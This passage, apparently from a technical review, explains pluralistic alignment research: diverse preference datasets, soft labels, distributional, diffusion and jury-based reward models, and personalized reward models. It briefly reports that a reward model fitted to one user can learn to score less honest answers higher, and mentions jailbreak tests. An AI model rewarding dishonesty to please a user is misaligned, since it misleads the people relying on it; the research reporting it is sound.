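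They then tested whether models could learn a preference from each kind of answer set. GPT-4o played a rater who always favoured one value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained models on its choices. Models trained on ordinary answers, even those from PRISM's 21 different models, expressed the favoured value hardly more than the originals did. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers expressed it more than the originals in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

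Zhang and colleagues used the second method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same set of answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how their opinions differ.

This work concerns values, but the same problem would affect manners. Suppose Ruth dislikes chatty replies, and all four answers to her question about bread open with "Great question!" She picks the most useful one, and the dataset records that she preferred a chatty answer. To learn how direct or formal people want answers to be, developers have to offer answers that differ in those qualities.

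### Preferences built from a survey

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built the dataset of that name from the Integrated Values Survey, because paying people in dozens of countries to compare answers is expensive. Interviewers for the survey had questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers took 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each national sample by sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's survey answers into invented dilemmas, each with one reply that the person would presumably prefer and one that they wouldn't. This produced about 500,000 examples.

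PLURAL is written entirely in English to reduce language differences and isolate values, so it can't show whether Brazilians like a warmer tone than Japanese people do. It also contains no human judgements of AI answers. Its preferences are inferred from what people told an interviewer about subjects such as family, work and religion.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries. Their errors against published profiles of national culture were between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India) smaller than the original model's. People in three of the countries then compared answers from the trained and original models. Indian and Japanese evaluators picked the trained model's answer about 70 per cent of the time. Brazilian evaluators picked it 58 per cent of the time, which could be due to chance.

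But they judged which reply was more typical of values in their country, and someone can recognise an answer as typically Indian and still not want it.

### How much a person's country predicts

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to guess which of five countries a person came from, using only that person's survey answers. It was right 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Predicting a single preference from someone's country, as a developer must do when setting a default, is much harder, because the program could combine many answers to guess the country.

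In an invented example, people in two countries answer 40 unrelated questions, and the national averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations on each. A guess at someone's country based on one answer is right about 58 per cent of the time. The best guess based on all 40 answers is right about 90 per cent of the time, because the combined gap is 0.4 × √40, or about 2.5 standard deviations. Nationality still accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in any one answer, and the rest is variation among people from the same country.

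The real surveys also found wide variation within countries. In PRISM's American sample, the most popular model was a participant's first choice in at most 45 per cent of the line-ups that included it, usually alongside three others. Kirk and colleagues also found that some people who had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, preferred different answers.

The best evidence of how politeness varies within a group comes from a small study. Elsweiler and colleagues analysed 30 conversations in which native English speakers from Britain and the United States followed a recipe with help from a chat assistant secretly played by a person. They counted requests, thanks, apologies and similar acts, then used an algorithm to sort the users into four groups.

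| Style | Users | Typical message |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 1 | "I'm ready for the next step" |
| Polite and engaged | 7 | "Thanks, next step please" |
| Curious, with some courtesies | 6 | "Do I need to remove the zest?" |
| Efficient | 16 | "next" |

The group boundaries are partly arbitrary, because the algorithm would have split almost any data into four groups. The table also describes how people wrote, which may differ from what they liked to read. Still, a developer who knew only that these people spoke English could not have guessed who would write "next" and who would apologise for asking a question.

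Nationality makes some difference among English speakers. Elsweiler and colleagues cite research showing that "please" is routine in British requests but that Americans often avoid it, especially where one person has power over the other. In another study they cite, British students were deferential when emailing lecturers, while Australian students wrote as if to equals.

None of the three large datasets measures how much of the variation in preferred directness or formality is between countries. Manners might be more uniform within a country than values are, because they are conventions people learn to get along with each other. Nearly every Japanese office worker knows how to address a supervisor, whatever their religious views. But people who know the convention for an email to a supervisor may not want the same formality from a chatbot at home.

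### Defaults for everyone and defaults by nationality

An assistant needs a default manner before it knows anything about the user. If developers choose one default for the whole world, they impose the manners of whichever group supplied most of the judgements. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by having different samples of 100 people choose one model for everybody. When only men chose, the results tended to be worse for everyone else. When only white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole population was slightly better than with a representative sample, but non-white people were worse off.

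Choosing the default by nationality avoids some of this but creates a different problem. Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in another prefer blunt answers, and the two countries are the same size. A blunt default everywhere suits half of all users. A blunt default in the first country and a gentle one in the second suits 60 per cent, but the other 40 per cent still get a manner they dislike, now because the developer assumed they were like most people in their country.

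Agarwal and colleagues describe much the same dilemma. They say a model that applies the typical values of a user's country risks stereotyping, while one that takes no account of national tendencies risks understating real differences. Their own five trained models also understated these differences, keeping only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' published profiles.

Nationality is also hard to infer from a user's location or language. A Brazilian nurse in Osaka has a Japanese address, and people who grow up with two languages often make requests in a style between the two. A national default is most defensible as a first guess that the user can easily override by changing a setting or giving feedback that the assistant learns from. The assistant should drop the guess sooner for countries with larger internal differences.

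### What should stay the same in every country

If Colin were Japanese, he might want a more formal answer to his question about paracetamol, but eight grams a day would still damage his liver. Some correct answers do depend on which country the reader is in, such as the number to ring for an ambulance. A British tourist in Tokyo needs the Japanese number, whatever style of reply they prefer.

Values need separate treatment from manners and plain facts. When a survey respondent said bribery could be justified, PLURAL includes replies that justify it. Agarwal and colleagues chose to reproduce people's views faithfully and leave others to decide how to use them. An assistant can accurately report that many people in a country accept bribery, but their acceptance doesn't make a bribe legal or show that a particular user ought to pay one. Developers therefore shouldn't treat a national majority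 on such a question as they would a national preference for formal greetings.

A user's conversational style can change how much an assistant tells them. Elsweiler and colleagues simulated 18,000 cooking conversations in which one language model played a user with a set style and another played the assistant. They counted the words and the separate pieces of useful information the assistant gave for each recipe step.

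| Assistant | Words, efficient user | Words, curious user | Pieces of information, efficient user | Pieces of information, curious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | 43 | 77 | 1.59 | 2.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 | 70 | 1.87 | 2.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30 | 58 | 1.46 | 2.02 |

Curious users got 63 to 89 per cent more words but only 21 to 38 per cent more information. Users who insulted the assistant got longer replies than polite and engaged users, but about the same amount of information.

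Part of the gap is reasonable, since someone who types "next" may want to get on with the cooking. But a person who writes curtly out of habit isn't asking for less information. If curtness is more common in some countries, people there could get less information from the same assistant, although no developer chose this. The assistants tested were small models, and the users were simulated.

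## Reward models that keep the range of preferences

The cook who types "next" and the cook who asks about the zest would probably rate the same reply differently, but an ordinary reward model gives it one score for both. Researchers have developed reward models that preserve more of the disagreement among raters. The simplest learn what share of raters chose each answer, and the most elaborate generate dozens of possible scores for one answer.

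### Soft labels

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the single sentence about sleep and 30 prefer the plan. A hard label records only that the sentence won. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model can always fit that label better by widening the gap between the two scores, so training pushes it towards certainty. A soft label records the 0.7 share, so the best gap is 0.85 and a wider one fits worse.

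Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of label on three classification tasks. In one, about seven people had rated the politeness of each of 3,700 texts, using five classes. The researchers trained the same small network on the majority verdicts and on the full shares of votes. They then measured how far its predictions were from the raters' votes with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

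KL = sum over categories of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of raters who chose a category and q is the probability that the model gives it. If 60, 30 and 10 per cent of raters choose "polite", "neutral" and "rude", a model that predicts exactly those shares has a KL of 0. One that predicts 90, 8 and 2 per cent has a KL of 0.31, mainly because it gives "neutral" too little probability.

On the politeness task, soft labels reduced the KL from 0.43 to 0.36 and left accuracy at 52 per cent. The model's uncertainty about each text also matched the raters' disagreement about it more closely. On a task where 100 people judged, for each example, whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent. The KL fell by 13 and 16 per cent on the two language tasks. Singh and colleagues give an average reduction of 32 per cent, but that figure fits only their picture-sorting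 task.

They argue that when people legitimately disagree, models should be trained to match the distribution of votes, rather than treating the votes as a noisy estimate of a single right label. That is convincing for politeness, but it would be a bad rule for Colin's paracetamol. If 30 per cent of raters approved of eight grams, a soft label would teach the model to favour the dangerous dose 30 per cent of the time.

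Soft labels also preserve less about raters' disagreement in a reward model than in a classifier. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley-Terry formula can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A small gap may therefore mean either that raters found the answers about equally good or that they had strong and opposite preferences.

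### Why training on mixed groups works like a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

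In the sleep example, 70 per cent of users prefer the sentence to the plan and 40 per cent prefer it to the paragraph, so its Borda count is the average, 55 per cent. The plan's is 50 and the paragraph's is 45, so the best-fitting scores put the sentence first.

A vote also does not measure how much each person gains. Suppose 60 per cent of users gain 1 point of benefit from a short answer and nothing from a long one, while 40 per cent gain 5 points from the long answer and nothing from the short one.

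| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 60% | 40% |
| Average benefit per user | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 |

A reward model trained on the votes favours the short answer, even though the long one has the greater average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, American aid for students from low-income families. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves most users a little reading, but a minority may not learn how they could afford college.

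A better algorithm can't fix this, because the votes don't contain the missing information. If the 40 per cent gained only half a point each from the long answer, its average benefit would be 0.2 and the short answer would be the better choice, but everybody would vote as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons, however many it has. They also proved that votes and averages rank answers in the same order if individual reactions vary randomly around the average in the same way for every answer. Variation from careless clicking might come close to meeting this condition, but reactions to a joke-filled answer and a plain one would not, because the jokes divide people more.

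The average isn't always the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it can be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. It is also unclear what it would mean for one reader to enjoy a long answer five times as much as another enjoys a short one, though comparing a lost grant with an extra minute of reading is easier.

The Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the dataset. Suppose developers add a rambling version of the long answer. Everybody likes it less than the long answer, but people who like long answers still prefer it to the short one. Sixty per cent of people prefer the short answer to either of the others, so its Borda count is 60. Forty per cent prefer the long answer to the short one, and everybody prefers it to the rambling one, so its count is 70. The long answer now comes first, even though nobody's preferences have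 changed.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) examines this effect in direct preference optimization, a method that trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In one example with three possible answers, raising one answer's share of the data from 2 to 4 per cent changed which of the other two the method ranked higher. Unlimited data would not remove the problem. In a test on summaries, the method favoured medium-length ones that no group of users strongly wanted.

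### A mean and a variance for each answer

A reward model can output two numbers per answer, a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve of the scores that different raters would give. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this formula for the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability: Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. A wider spread in either answer's scores brings the prediction closer to 0.5.

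They trained this model to make the recorded winners as probable as possible, using an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained on each half separately, differences between answers accounted for 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in predicted scores, and the spread within each answer accounted for the rest. When they trained on the combined data, the share from differences between answers fell to 53 per cent. The model's predictions thus reflected the raters' different standards, although its input did not identify them.

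Knowing only which response won isn't enough to determine how wide the spread is. If every mean and every standard deviation is multiplied by four, the fraction in the formula stays the same, and so does every predicted vote. Adding the same amount to every mean also leaves the predicted votes unchanged.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who compiled the causes of diverging preferences, get round part of this problem by using the strength of each preference. They model the difference between a rater's scores for the two answers as a bell curve:

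rA − rB ~ Normal(mean = μA − μB, variance = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

The correlation ρ is there because a rater who likes one answer will probably like a similar one. In training, the researchers base it on the share of raters who marked the pair as a tie. They then divide the curve into regions. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything above 1.5 as a significant preference for A, with matching regions for B. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of raters who will give that verdict, and training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares.

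The two invented curves in this table both predict that 69 per cent of raters will score A above B.

| Verdict | Mean difference 0.25, standard deviation 0.5 | Mean difference 1, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 1% | 40% |
| A slightly better | 30% | 20% |
| Tie | 62% | 17% |
| B slightly better | 7% | 12% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 11% |

Most people in the first crowd hardly care, while people in the second care a lot and some of them want the opposite answer. Developers lose this distinction if they discard the strength of preferences before training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues set the cut-points by hand at 0.5 and 1.5, while *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes learning them from the data.

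### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues pin down the scale by adding judgements of single answers. Each answer gets a rough label of bad, normal or good, which shows whether it passes a lower threshold τ1 and an upper threshold τ2. Let q1 and q2 be the probabilities that it passes each one, and let z1 and z2 be the matching distances in standard deviations, so that q1 = Φ(z1) and q2 = Φ(z2). That makes two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is:

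σ = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2)

μ = τ1 + σ × z1

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84 per cent of raters call a plain answer at least normal and 16 per cent call it good, then z1 is 1 and z2 is −1, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures for a jokey answer are 69 and 31 per cent, its mean is also 0 but its standard deviation is 2. Comparisons between the two answers would split evenly, so they would not reveal the difference in standard deviation.

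The researchers trained small reward models on four datasets with several raters per pair, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. When trained on MultiPref, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model picked the better answer in 71.7 per cent of RewardBench's test pairs, compared with 73.2 per cent for a mean-and-variance model without anchors and 78.4 to 82.1 per cent for the versions with anchors. The method kept most of its advantage with anchors for only half of the data. The gains were much smaller on PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, where one anchored version trained on MultiPref scored 58.2 per cent, below the ordinary model's 59.3 per cent.

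Fang and colleagues produced these anchors with another reward model or an LLM judge, because existing datasets rarely include such labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra knowledge in a stronger model's labels. The spread is also harder to interpret as disagreement between people when it depends partly on one model's rating of each answer. Raters could supply the labels themselves, since rating an answer bad, normal or good takes little longer than choosing between two.

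### A probability for each rating

A bell curve has only one peak. If half the raters give an answer 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, a bell curve centred on 3 peaks at a rating nobody gave. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore also trained a model that predicts a separate probability for each of the five helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. The model compares two answers by their average predicted ratings, and it measures how divisive an answer is by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. The evenly split answer scores 0.25, and one that everybody rates 3 scores 0.

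They then tested whether reward models could find the pairs on which raters had significant and opposite preferences, using 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy is the share of individual raters' choices that the model predicted.

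| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70B, single score | 63.8% | 0.40 | not tested | not tested |
| Bradley-Terry on majority verdicts | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry on every rater's verdict | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, trained on winners only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
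| Mean and variance, KL training | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Five rating categories, KL training | not applicable | not applicable | 65.9% | 0.65 |

All the single-score models, including three not in the table, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so they identified diverging preferences no better than chance. The researchers treated a small gap between a model's scores for two answers as a sign that raters disagreed. But raters often split over very different answers, such as a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer about a necklace, and a single-score model tends to score one of them much higher. One such model, trained on HelpSteer2's average ratings, gave the two answers scores 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie, and 1.34 apart when they had significant and opposite preferences.

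The distributional models did better, and KL training made them about as accurate as single-score models at predicting individual choices. But 0.65 is still a weak result. Preferences diverge significantly on about 15 per cent of HelpSteer2's pairs. If a developer used the best model to flag the 15 per cent of pairs that looked most divisive, a rough calculation suggests that only a little over a quarter of them would be.

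### A set of reward functions that matches the split

Developers can train several reward functions that each have definite preferences, instead of one model with a spread of scores. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the weighted share of functions that prefer A equals the share of raters who prefer A.

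For the three answers about sleep, a calibrated set needs three functions. One has a weight of 40 per cent and ranks the sentence first, then the plan, then the paragraph. The other two use the rankings of the two groups of 30, with weights of 30 per cent each. Together they reproduce all three votes exactly, which no single score can do, because a single score puts the answers in one order.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set can come close. They build the set one function at a time. The first function learns from soft labels, and each later one learns from the set's remaining error, after which the researchers adjust all the weights. They compared these sets with an ideal single reward function that always picks the majority's choice. On a 70 to 30 split, that function predicts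 100 per cent, so its squared error is at least 0.3², or 0.09. On four datasets, sets of two to four functions had a lower error than the ideal single function, and improvement levelled off at about six.

The functions in such a set don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. For example, half of all users might rank short answers first, then medium, then long, while the other half rank them in the reverse order. Or half might rank them short, long, medium, and the other half medium, long, short. Users split evenly on every pair in both cases, so their votes can't show which case is real, even though nobody likes medium answers best in the first and half of the users do in the second.

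Halpern and colleagues say that recovering people's first choices would require richer data, such as rankings of several answers. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) make a similar case for what they call ternary preferences in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. According to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that choices between two answers can blend the preferences of unrecorded groups so thoroughly that no method can separate them without more structure.

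Developers can train one version of the assistant on each function in the set. They can then show the user several answers, use the version that best matches what the user has asked for, or pick a version at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues suggest random choice for creative work, where variety is valuable. But it satisfies individual tastes poorly, because in the crowd that splits 70 to 30 it would give only 58 per cent of people the answer they prefer, compared with 70 per cent if everybody got the majority's choice.

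Calibration can be harmful on questions of fact. If 20 per cent of raters approve of the eight-gram dose, functions with 20 per cent of the weight in a calibrated set will approve of it too. Halpern and colleagues advise against relying on calibration for sensitive questions. They also show that removing functions that disagree with raters unusually often reduces accuracy only slightly. Doing so might not remove a function that is wrong about medicines but agrees with most people about everything else.

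### Diffusion reward models

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) drops the assumption that the distribution of scores has a particular shape. It adapts a technique from image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step.

1. A frozen language model reads the prompt and the answer and turns them into a list of numbers.
2. In training, the system adds random noise to a known rating, and a small network learns to predict what noise was added, given the numbers from the first step.
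3. To score a new answer, the network starts from a random value and removes the predicted noise in ten steps, which leaves one possible rating.
4. The system repeats this from 32 random starting points, and the 32 ratings approximate the distribution.

The ratings can form one cluster or several. The researchers can average them into an ordinary score, or use their spread. One version of the model scores 19 attributes at once. It averaged 66.2 per cent on a group of standard tests, while ArmoRM, which was trained on the same data but gives a single score for each attribute, averaged 62.3. On one of these tests, accuracy was 56.5 per cent with a single sample and 65.6 with the average of all 32.

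Wang, He and colleagues also compared the samples with HelpSteer2's individual ratings. The samples for helpfulness formed separate clusters for 37.6 per cent of answers whose ratings were within a point of each other, and for 63.2 per cent of answers that had received both low and high ratings, so the clusters only partly reflect real disagreement. The model's predictions were closer to the raters' helpfulness scores than a single fixed distribution used for every answer. For correctness, the fixed distribution was slightly closer on two of the three measures.

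### Jury learning

None of these models records which people hold which opinions. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object that a developer who knows 40 per cent of people will call a comment toxic still doesn't know who those people are or why they think so. Their method, designed for moderating online comments, makes the choice of judges explicit.

1. **Choose the jurors.** A developer fills twelve seats by describing who should sit in each, for instance six women and six men, or people with particular experience. The system draws matching raters from the dataset.
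2. **Predict each juror's verdict.** A model estimates how each of those raters would score a comment that none of them has seen, using the text, the rater's past scores and the groups the rater belongs to.
3. **Aggregate.** The system averages the twelve predicted scores, or takes a majority vote if the verdicts are yes or no.
4. **Repeat.** It draws many juries that fit the same description and reports the median result, along with how often the juries differed.

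Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. An ordinary model that predicts one score per comment missed an individual's score by 0.90 points on average. A version given only the rater's groups, such as gender, race and politics, was off by 0.81, and the full version by 0.61. Information about the individual therefore helped more than information about the groups, which fits the wide variation within countries.

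The ordinary model also predicted some groups' ratings less accurately than others'. Its error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the full jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62. When 16 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original dataset, and these juries changed the outcome for 14 per cent of comments.

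A jury suits an assistant's answers because a developer can choose different jurors for different parts of an answer. Gordon and colleagues give the example of choosing doctors with particular training to judge a disputed medical scan. For Colin's question, pharmacists could judge the dose and people with tastes like his could judge the tone. But the dataset has to record such characteristics, and the jurors' verdicts are still predictions. If the model is wrong about most pharmacists in the same way, most of the predicted jurors will agree on a wrong verdict.

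### When a wide spread should count against an answer

Developers have to decide what to do with a spread once they have measured it. A common proposal is to subtract part of it from the score, so that training avoids answers that some people rate badly. Wang, He and colleagues use μ − 0.4σ. Here is what that does to three invented answers about bread, rated from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 0.4 × standard deviation |
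|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the fridge, in a tidy list | Half 1, half 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Correct, with a lot of jokes | Half 1, half 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Correct and plain | Half 2, half 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Raters who know about bread mark down the fridge answer, and raters who dislike jokes mark down the jokey one. The penalty for disagreement treats the two answers identically and ranks the plain one first. This works well for the fridge answer, because disagreement over a fact is a sign that the answer may be wrong. But an assistant trained on these scores will also learn not to joke with anybody, including the half of users who would have given the jokey answer full marks.

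Penalising spread has worked well where the disagreement was about substance. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. Their model, which predicts a probability for each score, did so 32 per cent of the time when they used the mean of the distribution and 13 per cent when they used the bottom 1 per cent. Its accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 66 per cent. Raters judging harmlessness had strongly disliked the harmful answers, and using the bottom of the distribution gives their judgements more weight.

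Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. The diffusion model's penalty improved its choice of the best answer by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Fang and colleagues also got better results with scores from the lower part of the curve, but they measured success with a single-score reward model, which cannot show whether some readers lost a style they loved. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that training with a variance penalty produces answers whose scores vary much less, even with a simulated population of diverse scorers. However, it defines the true reward as the midpoint of the range of scores, so its test treats every departure from the midpoint as noise and favours answers that nobody minds.

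The spread doesn't show which kind of disagreement produced it. When human ratings were polarised, the diffusion model's samples formed separate clusters almost as often for correctness (62.0 per cent of answers) as for helpfulness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used their five-category model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark based on real conversations. In 21 of them the issue was whether to comply or refuse, and in eight the prompt was ambiguous, neither of which is a simple matter of taste.

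Some researchers try to sort the disagreements before training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out labels it classes as logically inconsistent and keeps what it calls subjective ambiguity. In its example, two raters prefer the same answer, but one calls the rejected answer "normal" and the other calls it "bad". By that definition, legitimate disagreement covers only how much better an answer is. It excludes the disagreement between Ruth and a friend who prefers ten sentences to three, because they disagree about which answer is better.

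Repeated questions offer a more principled test. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a simple identity for two-way choices:

(chance that two raters disagree) − (chance that one rater disagrees with themselves when asked again) = τ / 2

Here τ measures how much raters persistently differ from one another. In both crowds that chose the sentence about sleep by 70 to 30, two random raters have a 42 per cent chance of disagreeing. In the crowd with 60 random clickers, a rater who answers twice has a 30 per cent chance of contradicting themselves, and subtracting this from 42 leaves 12 points. In the crowd of careful readers, nobody contradicts themselves, so the difference is the full 42 points.

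Repeated labels can therefore separate noise from lasting differences, which a single round of votes can't do. Developers can't remove the noise by dismissing a few bad raters. In the harmfulness ratings that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* analyses, inconsistency varied continuously, with no separate group of careless people. Repeated labels don't separate taste from error, though, because a firmly held mistake about bread counts towards τ just as a lasting dislike of jokes does.

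Lowering an answer's score when raters disagree is safest if they have judged one component of helpfulness at a time. A cautious score is reasonable when they disagree about whether a dose is safe, until somebody checks the dose, but lowering the score for jokes because raters disagree about them just gives everybody the same plain answer. The spread of ratings shows that a single default will disappoint many users, but to choose an answer for a particular user, a developer also needs to know where in the spread that user falls.

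## Reward models fitted to one user

A personalized reward model takes information about the user as input, along with the prompt and the answer, so a ten-sentence answer about bread can score low for Ruth and high for the friend who finds three sentences too few. Researchers have tried four forms of this information: a list of numbers that a network infers from the user's past choices, a set of weights on a few shared types of user, a written description of the user, and the past choices themselves, placed in the model's prompt.

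### A code for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, start from a population in which some people want concise answers and others want detailed ones. For Ruth, their method works like this:

1. Ruth compares a few pairs of answers. The researchers liken this to a short survey of two to eight questions.
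2. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A small network, the encoder, reads these lists along with Ruth's choices and produces a bell curve over possible user codes. A code, z, is another list of numbers, which stands for whatever sets Ruth's choices apart from other people's. The curve is wide if her choices leave room for doubt.
3. The system draws a code from the curve, and the reward model scores new answers using the code as well as the text.
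4. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that Ruth picks one answer over the other, given her code z.

Training needs choices from many people and a record of which choices came from the same person. The encoder reads some of a person's choices, and the reward model has to predict another one. Training maximises:

log P(the person's choice | z) − KL(the person's curve, a standard bell curve)

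The KL term penalises codes that stray from the standard normal distribution, so the encoder uses the code only as far as it helps to predict choices. It learns that length matters from those choices alone.

A few choices can be enough to infer a user's taste. Suppose 70 per cent of users like short answers, 30 per cent like long ones, and everybody picks the kind they like 80 per cent of the time. Each short answer that a user, Ruth, picks multiplies the odds that she likes short answers by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After three, the odds have risen from 7/3 to 7/3 × 64, or about 149 to 1. If she picks one short answer and two long ones, the odds are 7/3 × 1/4, which is a 37 per cent chance that she likes short answers, so the model should not strongly favour either length.

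Some questions reveal more about a user than others. Everyone prefers the right ambulance number to a wrong one, so asking Ruth about that would reveal nothing about her. Poddar and colleagues pick the questions whose answers should narrow the curve most. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

A user's choices reveal only the difference between two answers' scores, so different user codes can produce scores on very different scales. This disrupts the training of an assistant that has to serve every kind of user. One remedy is to replace an answer's score with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other answers in the data. This is the Borda count, computed for one user instead of a crowd.

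To test the method on language models, the researchers simulated users from a dataset that scores answers for several qualities. One kind of user always preferred the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. The researchers dropped pairs of answers on which all users agreed. A harder version of the test had four kinds of user.

| Reward model | Two kinds of user, GPT-2 | Four kinds, GPT-2 | Two kinds, Llama 2 7B |
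|---|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | 49.8% | 53.5% | 47.2% |
| A range of scores for everyone | 49.6% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| A score that depends on the user code | 74.8% | 61.5% | 76.4% |

The two kinds of user disagreed on every remaining pair, so a model that knew nothing about the user could hardly do better than chance, and this design explains much of the size of the gain. The test also gives an early sign that fitting a model to one user can reward dishonesty. Honesty is a substance component, but a simulated user who always wants the more helpful answer will sometimes want the less honest one, and the model succeeds by learning to score that answer higher.

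### A mix of shared types

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, assume that people differ in a limited number of ways. Each answer is a point in a space, each user has an ideal point, and the user prefers whichever answer is nearer to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes:

ideal point of user i = w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + ... (the weights are never negative and add up to 1)

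Suppose the only dimension is length, and the prototypes are 50 words and 350 words. Ruth, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, has an ideal length of 80 words, so she prefers a 100-word answer to a 200-word one. Her friend, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, has an ideal length of 230 words and prefers the longer answer. In the real model, the space has many dimensions, and training finds the prototypes.

For a new user, the developer keeps the prototypes fixed and estimates only the weights. Before the user has made any choices, the developer can use the average user's weights as a guess. Using more prototypes requires more choices per person, and in simulations with too few choices, several prototypes did worse than one.

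PAL worked well on simulated users whose tastes were made to differ. Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pictures so that two groups of these users preferred different filters, and PAL predicted 95.2 per cent of choices, compared with 75.4 per cent for a model with one taste for everyone. On real people's choices between summaries, accuracy was 59.28 per cent with one prototype and 59.66 per cent with five. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the people who collected the summary dataset gave raters strict criteria and kept only those who agreed with the researchers' own answers, which filtered out differences in taste that no method could then recover.

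### A written description, or examples in the prompt

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, describe each user in plain words, which the user can read and object to, unlike a list of numbers. A language model guesses why the user preferred each answer and predicts the choice from that guess. The system discards guesses that led to wrong predictions and keeps the set that best predicts some of the user's other choices. The language model then writes a persona from the remaining guesses, and the system adds the past choices that most improve prediction. An LLM judge reads the persona and these choices before comparing new answers.

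Using a user's past choices raised the accuracy of a judge built on Llama 3.3 70B from 56.7 to 62.0 per cent on filtered votes from Chatbot Arena. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each extra choice the user supplied. Past choices were more informative than demographic details, which fits the jury-learning result that knowing the individual helps more than knowing the individual's groups.

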